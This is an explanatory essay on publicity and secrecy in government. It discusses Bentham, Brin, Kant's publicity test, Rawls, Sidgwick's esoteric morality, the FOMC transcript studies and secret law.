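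Tyler replies that Bentham limited what the state could ask of individuals. Officials could demand information only if the benefit to the community outweighed the expense and annoyance, and the constitution had to list in advance the kinds they might require. They could not ask about religious belief. A judge could fine someone who exposed painful family matters out of malice. These are real protections, but most of them rest on weighing costs and benefits, and officials who want the information will tend to find large benefits. Tyler rejects one common defence of Bentham, that his state would not have been oppressive because it would not have acted arbitrarily. A government could, without acting arbitrarily, apply a law that made everyone attend its rallies and sing patriotic songs.

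The best evidence that Bentham did not want everyone equally visible is the Sotimion, his residence for unmarried pregnant women. According to *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, the women could see their visitors without being seen, which let them keep in touch with friends, family and even lovers while avoiding disgrace. Bentham's prison used the same one-way view, but here it protects the unseen person from punishment. The article calls this the "soteric principle" and applies it to critics of the government, who may need to observe officials without revealing themselves. It also acknowledges that the Sotimion would have pressed poorer residents to conform to accepted standards. On this evidence, Bentham cared about whether the weaker party was watching or being watched, though he did not always protect her.

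### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the American novelist and physicist David Brin updated the idea of watching in both directions. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera. The second city keeps cameras out of many indoor places but has them in police headquarters, so that anyone can check what the camera operators are looking at. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and feared that bans would mostly stop ordinary people from using them while the powerful continued to do so. He therefore argued for reciprocal transparency, in which citizens can watch the people who watch them.

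Open cameras let the people under observation see into the inspector's lodge, which the Panopticon did not. But being able to watch officials does not give people equal power over them. A police officer who sees a man break a rule can arrest him immediately, while a man who sees an officer break one can only report it and hope that someone with authority over the officer cares. Open cameras would also help a violent husband follow his wife through the streets, and her ability to watch him in return would hardly make up for that.

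## Kant's test for unjust policies

Bentham's offices and registers, like Brin's cameras, restrain officials only if somebody looks. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test that an official can apply alone, by asking whether he could safely announce the principle he is acting on. Kant (1724–1804), a Prussian professor of philosophy, laid the essay out like a treaty, with numbered articles, in the year that Prussia made peace with revolutionary France. The test appears in the second of two appendices on the apparent conflict between politics and morality. Kant thought a ruler could use it to resolve many such conflicts.

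### The formula

Kant held that an action relating to the right of other human beings is wrong if its maxim "is incompatible with publicity" (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation).

The word "right" limits Kant's test to matters that law could govern. The test applies to a minister who resolves to jail editors for criticising him, but not to a man who resolves never to thank anyone, because he violates nobody's rights, however unpleasant he may be.

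A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Suppose a governor closes a bridge because his principle is to close any bridge his engineers find unsafe. This principle has to survive disclosure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the act itself and the actual motive behind it do not, so it does not matter if the governor also hopes to look careful before an election. But he has to be honest about which principle he is following. If he closed this bridge because its owner supports his rival, his maxim is to use safety powers against opponents, whatever the engineers found.

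Kant derived the principle of publicity from his idea of law. If we ignore everything about a legal system that depends on circumstances, such as who rules and what people happen to want, its capacity to be public remains. Justice is something everyone could know about, so nobody can justly claim what they could not claim openly. Kant called the principle "transcendental", meaning that it states a condition for justice to be possible at all and does not rest on experience. In *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, Novak (2025) cites a plainer version from Kant's drafts, in which a maxim conflicts with public law if announcing it would make it impossible to act on.

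Kant gives three signs that a maxim fails:

1. Announcing it would defeat its purpose.
2. It must stay secret if it is to succeed.
3. Avowing it would inevitably rouse everyone against it.

Suppose a mayor plans to buy farms cheaply and then route a new road through them. If he announced the plan, the farmers would raise their prices. He must actively conceal it rather than just keep quiet, because a talkative surveyor could also ruin the scheme. And if he publicly defended the principle that mayors may use their plans to enrich themselves, every taxpayer would have a reason to object.

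Self-defeat and general opposition do not always occur together. A king with a large army can announce a tax that everyone hates and still collect it. A bidder at an auction who announces the most he will pay defeats his own purpose, although he wrongs nobody by having a limit. Kant connects the two by claiming that if we can predict that everyone would oppose a maxim, without knowing anything about the particular people, the only possible explanation is that acting on it threatens everyone with injustice.

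### Rebels and rulers

Kant first applies the test to whether a people may overthrow a tyrant by force. He grants that the tyrant has violated their rights and suffers no injustice if he loses his throne, but he still thinks the rebels do wrong. He asks whether a people drawing up their constitution would dare to state in it that they intended to rebel on certain occasions. If they did, they would be claiming lawful power over the head of state, who would then not be the head, and they would have failed in their purpose of founding a state. The maxim of rebellion therefore has to stay secret.

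In an essay of 1793, Kant had already discussed how the English avoided this contradiction. After they drove out James II in 1688, they said he had abdicated rather than claim a right to depose him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that a head of state must have power that nobody may resist, and that there can be no state without such a head. Both assumptions are doubtful. Since 1968 the German constitution has given all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Kant could reply that this clause defends the constitution and does not permit people to overthrow it. But it still permits citizens, publicly and in advance, to resist a chancellor who seizes absolute power, and Germany has remained a state.

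According to Kant, a ruler can openly declare that he will execute the ringleaders of any rebellion, even if they sincerely believe that he broke the fundamental law first. Announcing this threat does not endanger his purpose, because Kant holds that every constitution must give the ruler irresistible power. Without it, he could not protect his subjects from one another and would have no right to command them. The announcement probably helps him, since a penalty deters only people who have heard of it. If the rebels win anyway, the ruler becomes an ordinary subject. He may not start a revolt to recover his throne, but he need not fear a trial for the way he governed.

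The threat passes Kant's test because the ruler is strong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not imply that a rational public would approve of it. A weaker ruler might provoke a revolt by issuing the same threat, and Kant does not say whether the threat would then be unjust.

### Treaties, neighbours and small states

Kant's other three cases concern relations between states. He applies the test to them only if the states have already formed some lawful association to keep the peace, because he thinks there is no public law between states without one.

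Suppose a king has promised an ally 10,000 soldiers and then finds that sending them would endanger his own country. He reasons that he made the promise as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, but that he is also the state's highest official, who answers to the state and must put its survival first. In that second role, he releases himself from the promise. Kant argues that if the king announced that he treated all his promises this way, other states would avoid him or ally against him, and he would gain nothing from the trick.

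In another case, several small states see a neighbour growing and consider attacking it before it has done them any harm. If they declared this policy, they would bring on the danger sooner, because the neighbour would attack first. Kant adds that their alliance would be a weak defence against a power that knew how to divide them.

Finally, a small state may divide the territory of a large one, which claims that it must absorb the small state to survive. If the large state published this principle, other small states would unite against it, or other great powers would fight it for the small state's territory. Kant warns that the wrong may be very great even though the victim is small.

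In each case the plan fails because other states protect themselves, so the result depends on their strength and willingness to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions situations like those of Cuba and Chechnya, in which a large state may know that nobody is likely to intervene. Such a state could announce that it intends to absorb a small neighbour and then do so. The case of the growing neighbour has a different weakness, because the small states' announcement defeats them only if the neighbour is ready to attack, which is what they feared. Kant may still be right to condemn attacks on a state that has harmed nobody, but that state's readiness to strike first is a poor reason to condemn them.

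### What passing proves

Kant called his publicity test merely negative because it can identify some unjust maxims, but passing it does not show that a maxim is just. In the translation that Novak quotes, he explains that anyone with clearly superior power "has no need to make any secret about his maxims". A conqueror can announce which province he will take next, and a government whose enforcement machines nobody could resist could be equally open about its unjust policies.

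Kant's test is hardest on people with little power, because they are more likely to need secrecy. In his example, the rebels must hide their plans from a tyrant who can announce his own, although Kant admits that the tyrant has violated their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, by this reasoning, the more powerful a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass the test. The test is therefore most useful against officials who need other people's cooperation, and a dictator's openness about a policy is not evidence that the policy is just.

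At the end of the appendix, Kant adds an affirmative formula: maxims that *need* publicity to achieve their end agree with both right and politics. A government guarantee of bank deposits is a modern example, since it prevents panics only if savers know about it. Kant argues that such a maxim must suit the public's general aim, which is happiness, and that promoting this aim is the proper task of politics. The maxim must also respect the public's rights, because it works by removing their distrust.

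Kant's affirmative formula concerns maxims that need publicity to succeed. He postponed the details to another occasion, and Novak reports that he never supplied them. In her account, García-Marzá doubts that this formula fits with the negative one, which required only that a maxim could be public. A maxim that needs publicity succeeds only if real people hear of it and approve, and pure reason cannot settle in advance whether they will. Wood is more sympathetic. On his reading, a policy that needs publicity already agrees with everyone's ends, and its makers disclose it to win the support it requires.

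Threats are a problem for Wood's reading. A ruler who burns one village for every tax collector killed needs the other villages to know his principle, or it will not frighten them. His maxim needs publicity as much as the deposit guarantee does, and it is plainly unjust. Kant's remark about removing distrust suggests avoiding this problem by applying the formula only to maxims that work by gaining trust. But then the trust would be the evidence of justice, and the need for publicity would add little.

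Zöller (2024), in *Republicity*, reads the two formulas together as a necessary and sufficient condition for politics to agree with right, although he says they give only a general assurance, not a guarantee in each case. This reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's warning about superior power, and it leaves out maxims that need neither secrecy nor publicity. For example, a rule that inspectors check the oldest bridges first works equally well whether or not drivers know about it, so it passes the negative test, but the affirmative formula does not apply to it.

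### Which public?

Kant does not say who makes up the public that hears the maxim. Many readers, including Davis, whom both Novak and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite, think he meant an ideal public of rational people who put the general interest ahead of their own. Kant's wording supports this reading, because he says that opposition to an unjust maxim is necessary and universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this hardly makes sense for a real public. Real people disagree about almost everything, and some profit from injustice.

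The states in Kant's examples form alliances, strike first and fight over territory, and his argument depends on their doing so. But the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the idea of a self-defeating plan does not apply to an ideal public, whose members only judge a maxim and do nothing to obstruct it. *How transcendental are Kant's principles of public law?* (2016) identifies a similar tension between Kant's pure principle and the observations about human behaviour that he uses to explain it. It proposes a moderate reading, in which the formulas are principles for making and enforcing laws.

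Zöller suggests a third possible audience, the people the policy would affect. If a city planned to bar a minority from its markets, most citizens might approve, but the excluded traders would object, and so would an ideal public. The affected people are easier to identify than an ideal public, but their objections are not always justified, since a landlord may object to a fair tax.

If an official applies Kant's test by imagining how a real public would react, the result depends on the prejudices and strength of whoever happens to be listening. With an ideal public, he has to work out what reasonable people would reject, which is most of what he wanted to learn from the test. The test is easy to apply, as Kant claimed, only with a real public whose reaction the official can predict.

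### Why self-defeat should count

Even if a maxim would certainly fail once people heard of it, it is not obvious why this makes it unjust. Kant offers no proof and compares the principle to an axiom, which is certain but cannot be demonstrated. David Luban gives a better answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sound. He argues that the failure is a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds.

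The king who releases himself from his treaties fails because other states refuse to rely on him. They are entitled to refuse, since he would be cheating them, so his failure counts against his maxim. Suppose instead that a hospital allocates kidneys by a complicated rule that saves more lives than a simple one. If the hospital published the rule, patients might distrust it merely because they prefer simple rules, and too few people would agree to donate. This failure would not show that the rule was unjust. Luban's condition also helps with planned police raids, which fail if the police announce them, though much depends on how generally one states the maxim.

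His answer makes the test more accurate but less independent, because an official must already be able to tell justified resistance from unjustified resistance to use it. Still, judging the resistance may be easier than judging the whole policy. A minister may not know whether his scheme is just overall, but he can often see that the people who would block it have a fair complaint.

Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) contrasts the Enlightenment's faith that ordinary people can think about politics for themselves with the older view, held by Plato and Machiavelli, that governments need lies. Luban also responds to the objection that real citizens are too ignorant for their resistance to show anything. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that the public's ignorance matters only if its leaders are less ignorant, which depends on how they became leaders.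 If the process picks people at random, or tends to reject the wise, officials have no reason to think that their secret plans are any less foolish than what the public would have chosen.

### Thought experiment and surveillance

Kant's test requires only hypothetical publicity, whereas Bentham's method requires actual publicity. A restaurant inspector who sells clean reports fails Kant's test because, if she announced her principle, nobody would believe her reports and restaurant owners would stop paying for them. But she faces no penalty for ignoring the result. Bentham's tribunal could ruin her reputation if someone notices what she is doing. It could also punish a judge for rightly acquitting an unpopular man, whereas an ideal public would not object to the acquittal.

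Luban connects hypothetical with actual publicity. He argues that the best way to make officials choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will become public. An official who expects to see his reasons in a newspaper has a motive to apply Kant's test honestly.

Kant also valued actual publicity. *Toward Perpetual Peace* begins by declaring invalid any peace treaty with a secret reservation that could lead to another war. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defended scholars' freedom to address the whole reading public, and two years later he asked how well people would think if they could not share their thoughts with others. He valued open discussion mainly because it corrects mistakes, while Bentham stressed catching officials who misbehave. Splichal (2002), in *The principle of publicity, public use of reason and social control*, argues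 that the case for press freedom came to rest on Bentham's "distrustful surveillance" and neglected Kant's concern with public reasoning. He thinks democracies should supplement this surveillance by giving private citizens a more equal chance to reason in public.

### Rawls's publicity condition

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), best known for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), revived the subject. In *Publicity and Privacy*, Müller (2024) thinks Kant and Rawls both tied liberalism firmly to publicity, but sees no direct line from Kant's test to Rawls's later idea of public reason. Public reason requires a state to justify its binding decisions with arguments that citizens of different beliefs can reasonably accept.

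Rawls's publicity condition applies to the principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it favours principles that meet three requirements. The principles must work without some people being ignorant of them. Citizens must be able to find out what the principles demand and check, at least roughly, whether others comply. Everyone should know the rules as if they had agreed to them together, and know that the others know them too. The condition is one reason why Rawls wanted society to distribute goods such as income and opportunities fairly, rather than happiness, since people can compare wages but cannot accurately measure one another's happiness.

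Rawls's publicity requirement is more demanding than Kant's test. A tyrant's threat passes Kant's test if nobody can stop him, whereas Rawls wanted principles that citizens could use to judge whether their institutions were just.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls asked for too much. In Britain during the Second World War, he wrote, people expected everyone, as a matter of justice, to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice this required. Observers often could not tell whether someone was doing enough, and some people could not tell whether they themselves were. Cohen argued that an honest effort was sufficient. Defenders of Rawls can accept this where the benefits far exceed the sacrifices, as they did in the war. Where the sacrifices are large compared with the benefits, a vague duty is less fair. A conscientious woman might take a gruelling job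 to help the poor, not realising that justice allows her to refuse it, and she could not tell whether anyone else was making a similar sacrifice.

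## Just secrets and open injustices

Kant's publicity test treats a policy's need for secrecy as a sign of injustice, but officials have to hide many plainly just policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state fighting a local mafia. If the police announced the date of a raid, the mafiosi would stay away and the raid would achieve nothing, but needing secrecy does not make the raid unjust.

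Informants and negotiators also need secrecy. A gang might kill an informant if the police published his name. A city willing to pay up to 3 million dollars for a fire-station site worth 2 million cannot reveal its limit, because the owner would then ask for 3 million.

David Luban adds the condition that a policy's failure under publicity counts against it only if the causes of that failure are morally justifiable. The mafiosi have no right to escape arrest, so their case is easy. The city's case is harder because the landowner may ask any price he likes. Defending the city requires a more general principle, that public buyers do not disclose their limits. The city can announce this principle without weakening its position, and the landowner has little reason to complain, since he presumably keeps his own lowest price to himself.

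### How general is the maxim?

The same move rescues the raid, but it can be repeated until hardly anything fails the test.

| Maxim | Could the police announce it? | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Raid 14 Mill Street at 5 a.m. on Tuesday | No, the suspects would leave | One raid |
| Raid suspects' homes without warning if a judge approves | Yes | Many raids, each with a check |
| Use surprise against suspected criminals | Yes | Also raids that no judge has approved |
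| Do whatever keeps the public safe | Yes | Possibly secret detention and torture |

All four maxims describe the raid on Mill Street, but only the most specific one fails the publicity test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same pattern in other cases. The more precisely an official states his maxim, the more likely announcing it is to defeat its purpose. Kant does not say how specific a maxim should be, so the test could condemn nearly every secret if maxims are very specific, or almost none if they are very vague.

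Kant's idea of a maxim helps a little. It excludes the most specific version of the principle being tested, since a date or an address is not part of anyone's principles. But requiring officials to be honest about their principles does not exclude the vaguest version, because an officer who tortures prisoners may sincerely believe that his principle is to keep the public safe.

In Luban's example of a dishonest court system, judges aim at peace, but people accept verdicts more readily if they think the judges aim at justice. Announcing this would defeat the judges' purpose. They could, however, announce a broader principle, that officials may hide one legitimate goal behind another when this serves the hidden goal best. According to the encyclopedia, publishing the broader principle would not defeat it. This is doubtful, because people who had read it would have reason to distrust every goal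 that officials professed. Still, the example shows how an official can escape the test by describing his deception in more general terms.

### Publicity about secrecy

The main repair lets officials keep particular secrets if they are open about the kinds of secret they keep. Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, explains Luban's version with the example of John Smith, an undercover officer. The police can't reveal that Smith is undercover without ruining his work, but they can reveal that they use undercover officers and let the public accept or reject the practice. If the public accepts it, Luban thinks the police may hide Smith's identity. But the government could not announce a policy of keeping all police activities secret without rousing opposition, because it would give officials unchecked power.

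The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), defend a similar view but ask for an actual debate, not just the possibility of one. In this second-order publicity, citizens and their representatives openly decide what officials may keep secret, who may do so and for how long. For example, a legislature might let the police hide an informant's name for 20 years if a judge agrees that the informant is in danger.

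An actual debate also makes the problem of generality less serious, because somebody has to write the rule down and opponents can object that it is too vague. "Do whatever keeps the public safe" passes Kant's test, but in a committee hearing someone would probably ask whether it covers torture. A frightened legislature may still pass a vague rule and leave officials to decide what it means.

Skerker objects that some legitimate methods stop working once the public knows they exist. Suppose a country buys chemical-resistant suits for its whole army. If a hostile neighbour learns of the purchase, it will realise that its secret chemical weapons programme has been discovered, so the buyer has to hide both the purchase and the threat that justifies it. Skerker tentatively concludes that a government may keep such secrets when it faces a significant threat, because everyone affected would have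 reason to agree to this in advance.

The officials who want the secrecy also decide how significant the threat is. Skerker admits that concealment prevents the public from knowing whether a programme is well run or corrupt. His argument shows that a strict rule of second-order publicity would sometimes lead to deaths, but it doesn't give the public a way to recognise those occasions.

### Neither confirming nor denying

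Refusing a request can give the secret away. Suppose a drug dealer uses a freedom-of-information law to ask whether the police have a file on him. If the police tell people without a file that none exists, and tell people with one that they cannot release it, the dealer will learn whether they are investigating him. To protect the file, they must give everyone the same answer, including people who have no file.

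American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this practice can pass the publicity test. Officials could announce that they will neither confirm nor deny a record's existence if confirming or denying it would defeat a legitimate reason for secrecy. The dealer would know that the police sometimes give this answer, and why, but would learn nothing about his own file. The encyclopedia adds that the public must be able to debate which reasons are legitimate, and that there must be procedural checks.

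Checks matter more for a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a record exists, than for an ordinary refusal. An applicant who is told that a record is a trade secret can dispute that, but after a Glomar response he may not know whether there is anything to dispute. An agency hiding an illegal search would send him the same letter. A public rule therefore gives little protection unless a judge or someone else can find out what is in the file.

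### Sidgwick's secret morality

Under second-order publicity, people at least know that officials keep secrets. Henry Sidgwick defended more secrecy than this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this doctrine should itself stay largely secret. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by the happiness they produced, and an act may have different effects if other people hear of it.

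Suppose a tax inspector finds that a widow would lose her home if she had to pay a 500-dollar penalty. If he cancels it secretly, she keeps her home and the treasury loses only 500 dollars. If he cancels it openly, thousands of people plead hardship, many of them falsely, and the treasury loses millions. By Sidgwick's reasoning, it may be right to cancel the penalty secretly but wrong to do so openly. If other inspectors would copy him carelessly, he should not tell them either. And if taxpayers would lose faith in the system on learning that inspectors believe in secret exceptions, the inspectors should hide that belief too. Sidgwick accepted this last step, although he stated it in a published book.

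He did not think every exception had to be secret. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but society can openly allow people to stay single because most will want to marry anyway. Openly permitting lies, however, would weaken people's dislike of lying and so make lies more common.

Sidgwick thought this secrecy necessary only because most people are not enlightened utilitarians. They lack the time to calculate consequences, and they may stretch an exception too far. The philosopher Adrian Piper replies that even enlightened utilitarians might need secrets. If everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever they calculated that breaking it would have better consequences, nobody could rely on promises when making plans.

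Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a British colonial governor. He objected that a few people would know the true morality and use it to manage everyone else, much as colonial officials managed people they considered unfit to rule themselves. The majority could not challenge the real reasons for a policy because they would never hear them. Luban thinks the label is too mild because Sidgwick's elite would also hide that it was keeping secrets. He prefers "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

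In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They accept that there are usually strong reasons for transparency, but these reasons also depend on consequences and so can be outweighed.

Brad Hooker, one of the philosophers they criticise, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Hooker judges acts by rules, and rules by the good they would do if people generally accepted them. He thinks moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach their children and use to justify themselves to others. He also points out an odd result of applying Sidgwick's standard to everything, including blame. The inspector might be right to cancel the penalty, yet his superior might also be right to punish him for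 it, because the punishment would deter careless imitators.

Cholbi (2020) argues in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* that an esoteric moral theory, if true, oddly gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. Defenders can answer that a theory may be true even if it would be harmful for everyone to believe it. In *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, Voiron and Puumala (2025) consider whether esoteric morality could help with climate change, where one person's emissions may be neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm.

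Under Hooker's approach, the tax office could help the widow without secrecy by publishing a rule that cancels penalties for anyone who proves that paying would make them lose their only home. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's case for secrecy then applies only where any published exception would invite too much fraud, and such cases probably exist. But an inspector who cancels his cousin's penalty can give the same defence as one who helps a widow, and outsiders who never hear of either act can't tell them apart. Even someone who shares Sidgwick's standard therefore has good reason not to trust officials to apply it.

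### An injustice in plain sight

Kant conceded that the powerful can be open about unjust policies, and South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 is a clear example. In most of the country, the act barred black Africans, about two-thirds of the population, from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered some 7% of South Africa. Parliament debated the bill in public, and the government published the act.

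This policy worked only if landowners and tenants knew about it, so announcing it did not defeat it, and it even seems to meet Kant's affirmative formula for maxims that need publicity. The announcement also roused no opposition that could stop the policy, since every member of parliament and the great majority of voters were white. Black leaders sent a delegation to London in 1914, but the British government declined to intervene. Second-order publicity could not help because there was no secret to debate. An ideal public would have rejected the act, but only because its members would have seen for themselves that it was unjust.

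Publicity gave material to critics of South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913. In *Native Life in South Africa* (1916), the journalist Sol Plaatje described the families that the act had driven from their homes. Parliament repealed the act in 1991.

### Debating before an audience

Another argument for secrecy is that officials do their jobs worse when they know they are being watched. The political theorist Jon Elster thinks an audience has both good and bad effects. In a public debate, a legislator can hardly admit that he supports a dam because it would raise the value of his land. He has to say it will help farmers, and he will look dishonest if he later opposes a dam that would help them more. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and thinks speakers may come to believe the arguments they repeat. But he also thinks an audience encourages grandstanding.

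The pressure to be consistent that stops a landowner from changing his excuse can also stop an honest delegate from admitting a mistake. James Madison said that if the delegates who wrote the US constitution in 1787 had committed themselves publicly, they would have felt bound to defend their first opinions.

The evidence for Elster's civilising effect is mixed. Daniel Naurin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Legislators may behave differently, since few people expect lobbyists to be impartial. Elster recommends that constitution writers combine private committees, where members can discuss seriously, with public debate in the full assembly, where any deal has to withstand scrutiny.

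In *Secret Government*, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues for much more secrecy. According to *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on the book's first three chapters, he wants legislators to vote by secret ballot, with only the totals made public. Suppose a group of corn growers donates to a legislator who promises to support a subsidy. No court will enforce the bargain, so the growers depend on the public record to see whether he kept his word. If his vote were secret, he could take the money and vote as he pleased, so the growers would have little reason to pay him. Ordinary taxpayers would lose less from the secrecy, because few of them check his votes on a subsidy that costs each of them only a dollar or two a year.

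However, the result of a secret ballot is still public, so the growers could promise a donation to every member of the committee if the subsidy passes. Voters would also no longer be able to check whether a legislator had kept his promises. Kogelmann accepts this loss because he thinks such promises lead to pandering. He suggests voters can instead judge whether their lives have improved, or choose someone whose background they trust. Neither method would expose a legislator who voted for a subsidy to his own farm.

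In *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, Kogelmann (2021) also recommends that legislators deliberate behind closed doors, but only with two safeguards. Members would publish statements explaining and criticising the decision afterwards, as several of the framers did in the *Federalist Papers*, and proportional representation would include more groups in the deliberation. The convention of 1787 shows why safeguards matter, since behind closed doors the slave states did not have to justify slavery and could simply threaten to stay out of the union. Proportional representation would not have helped the enslaved, though, because they had no votes.

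In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) defends the more moderate view that democratic ideals support both qualified duties to disclose and qualified permission to work in private.

### Prat's observed expert

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) uses a mathematical model to show how observing an expert can make the expert less useful. Prat distinguishes between seeing what the expert did and seeing how it turned out.

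His numerical example can describe a manager who invests a city's pension fund. Each year the manager chooses shares or bonds, and each is equally likely to be the better choice. He is equally likely to be good or bad at his job, and neither he nor the council knows which. A good manager always recognises a year when shares will do better, but in years when bonds will do better, his hunch is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss in any year. The manager cares only about the council's opinion of his ability.

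Suppose first that the council sees only whether he chose correctly. He follows his hunch, because that gives him the best chance of success. In a share year he is right with probability ¾ (the average of 1 for a good manager and ½ for a bad one), and in a bond year with probability ½. Overall, his chance of success is

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8

The council also learns something about him, since a success raises the probability that he is good from 50% to 60%.

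Now suppose that the council can see which investment he chose, and expects him to follow his hunch. If he buys bonds in a share year, he must be bad, because a good manager always recognises a share year. If he buys shares in a share year, the probability that he is good rises to two-thirds. In a bond year, the probability stays at one-half whichever he buys. Buying shares therefore never makes him look worse than buying bonds, and sometimes makes him look better, so he buys shares even when his hunch favours bonds. Once he ignores his hunches, his chance of success falls to one-half and the council learns nothing about his ability.

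The example assumes that a good manager has more of an advantage over a bad one in recognising one kind of year than the other. If the advantage were equal, he would still follow his hunch when observed. The manager in the example also has no opportunity to steal. A real council that could not see the fund's investments would not know if he had bought shares in his brother's company. Prat's argument is therefore narrower than a general defence of secrecy, and he finds that letting people see the consequences of decisions is beneficial.

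Committees may have the opposite problem. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose discussions and votes are both visible. Its members stick to their own first judgement, and the less able do so even when they believe it is wrong. Observation can therefore make officials too compliant or too stubborn, depending on which makes them look more competent.

### The central bankers' transcripts

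One real case is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish these after a five-year delay, and members expected it to publish future transcripts on the same terms. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

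In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it. They counted the words, questions and numbers used by the 19 members serving at the time, and used software to sort what the members said into topics. They looked separately at the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, and the freer discussion of policy, which Greenspan opened with his own proposal.

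| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economy discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

The average changes are weak evidence by themselves, because the economy also changed during these years and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with officials who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to make, whereas a recession or a change in editing should affect everybody. When the researchers repeated the comparison as if publication had begun in 1990, they found almost no such differences.

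Newcomers seem to have prepared better after 1993, bringing more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. But they also conformed more. They covered fewer topics in the policy discussion, and their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan's proposal rose by 3.5% relative to the veterans'.

Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what other members said later, in order to compare the benefit with the harm. Newcomers became more influential by this measure. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. This is some evidence against Kogelmann, who opposes publishing transcripts because an earlier study by Ellen Meade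 and David Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after 1993. But a member can influence what a committee talks about without improving its decisions, and Hansen and colleagues did not test whether the committee made better choices about interest rates.

*Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, by Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, finds that members learn from one another during meetings, so the loss of open argument could be serious. Calomiris (2020) thinks that members now settle embarrassing disagreements elsewhere, citing the voting record. Governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four times after 1993, a drop from five or six dissents a year to one every five years. The regional presidents dissented 72 times in the later period.

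Greenspan visited governors privately before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably do not explain the newcomers' behaviour, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left the governors out. The visits may help explain why governors stopped dissenting, but Greenspan's growing dominance over the board may also have contributed, and it could have silenced them even if the staff had erased every tape.

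## Secret laws and secrets nobody suspects

Many people who accept secret operations object to secret rules. A judge may issue a search warrant in private so that the suspect doesn't destroy the evidence, but anyone can look up the grounds for issuing one. *Secret Law* (Manes 2018) uses this comparison to argue that governments may hide particular searches but not the law of searches. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser similarly reads the US Constitution as sometimes allowing officials to carry out a law in secret, but only if the public knows the law.

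Manes counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding, whatever its title, so a manual or a memorandum can qualify but an order to search one house does not. The rule is secret if the general public cannot see it, even if some judges and members of Congress can. Many American examples come from the Office of Legal Counsel, a group of Justice Department lawyers whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, found that the government had classified at least 20% of the opinions the office issued between 1998 and 2013. She also counted 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, which was 42% of all the agreements the United States made with other countries in that period.

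Secret law differs from public law that hardly anyone reads. A taxpayer who has never opened the tax code can still pay an accountant to do so. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, argues that such obscurity is not necessarily a problem but becomes one when it keeps citizens from getting the information they need. The Roman emperor Caligula is said to have published his laws in tiny writing on high pillars, where people could not read them.

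### Why rules should be public

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed publication among eight requirements of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). In his view, a ruler who governs by hidden rules has failed to make law. Although he knew that ordinary people seldom read statutes, he thought publication was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred did, because readers can criticise a bad law and notice when officials ignore a good one.

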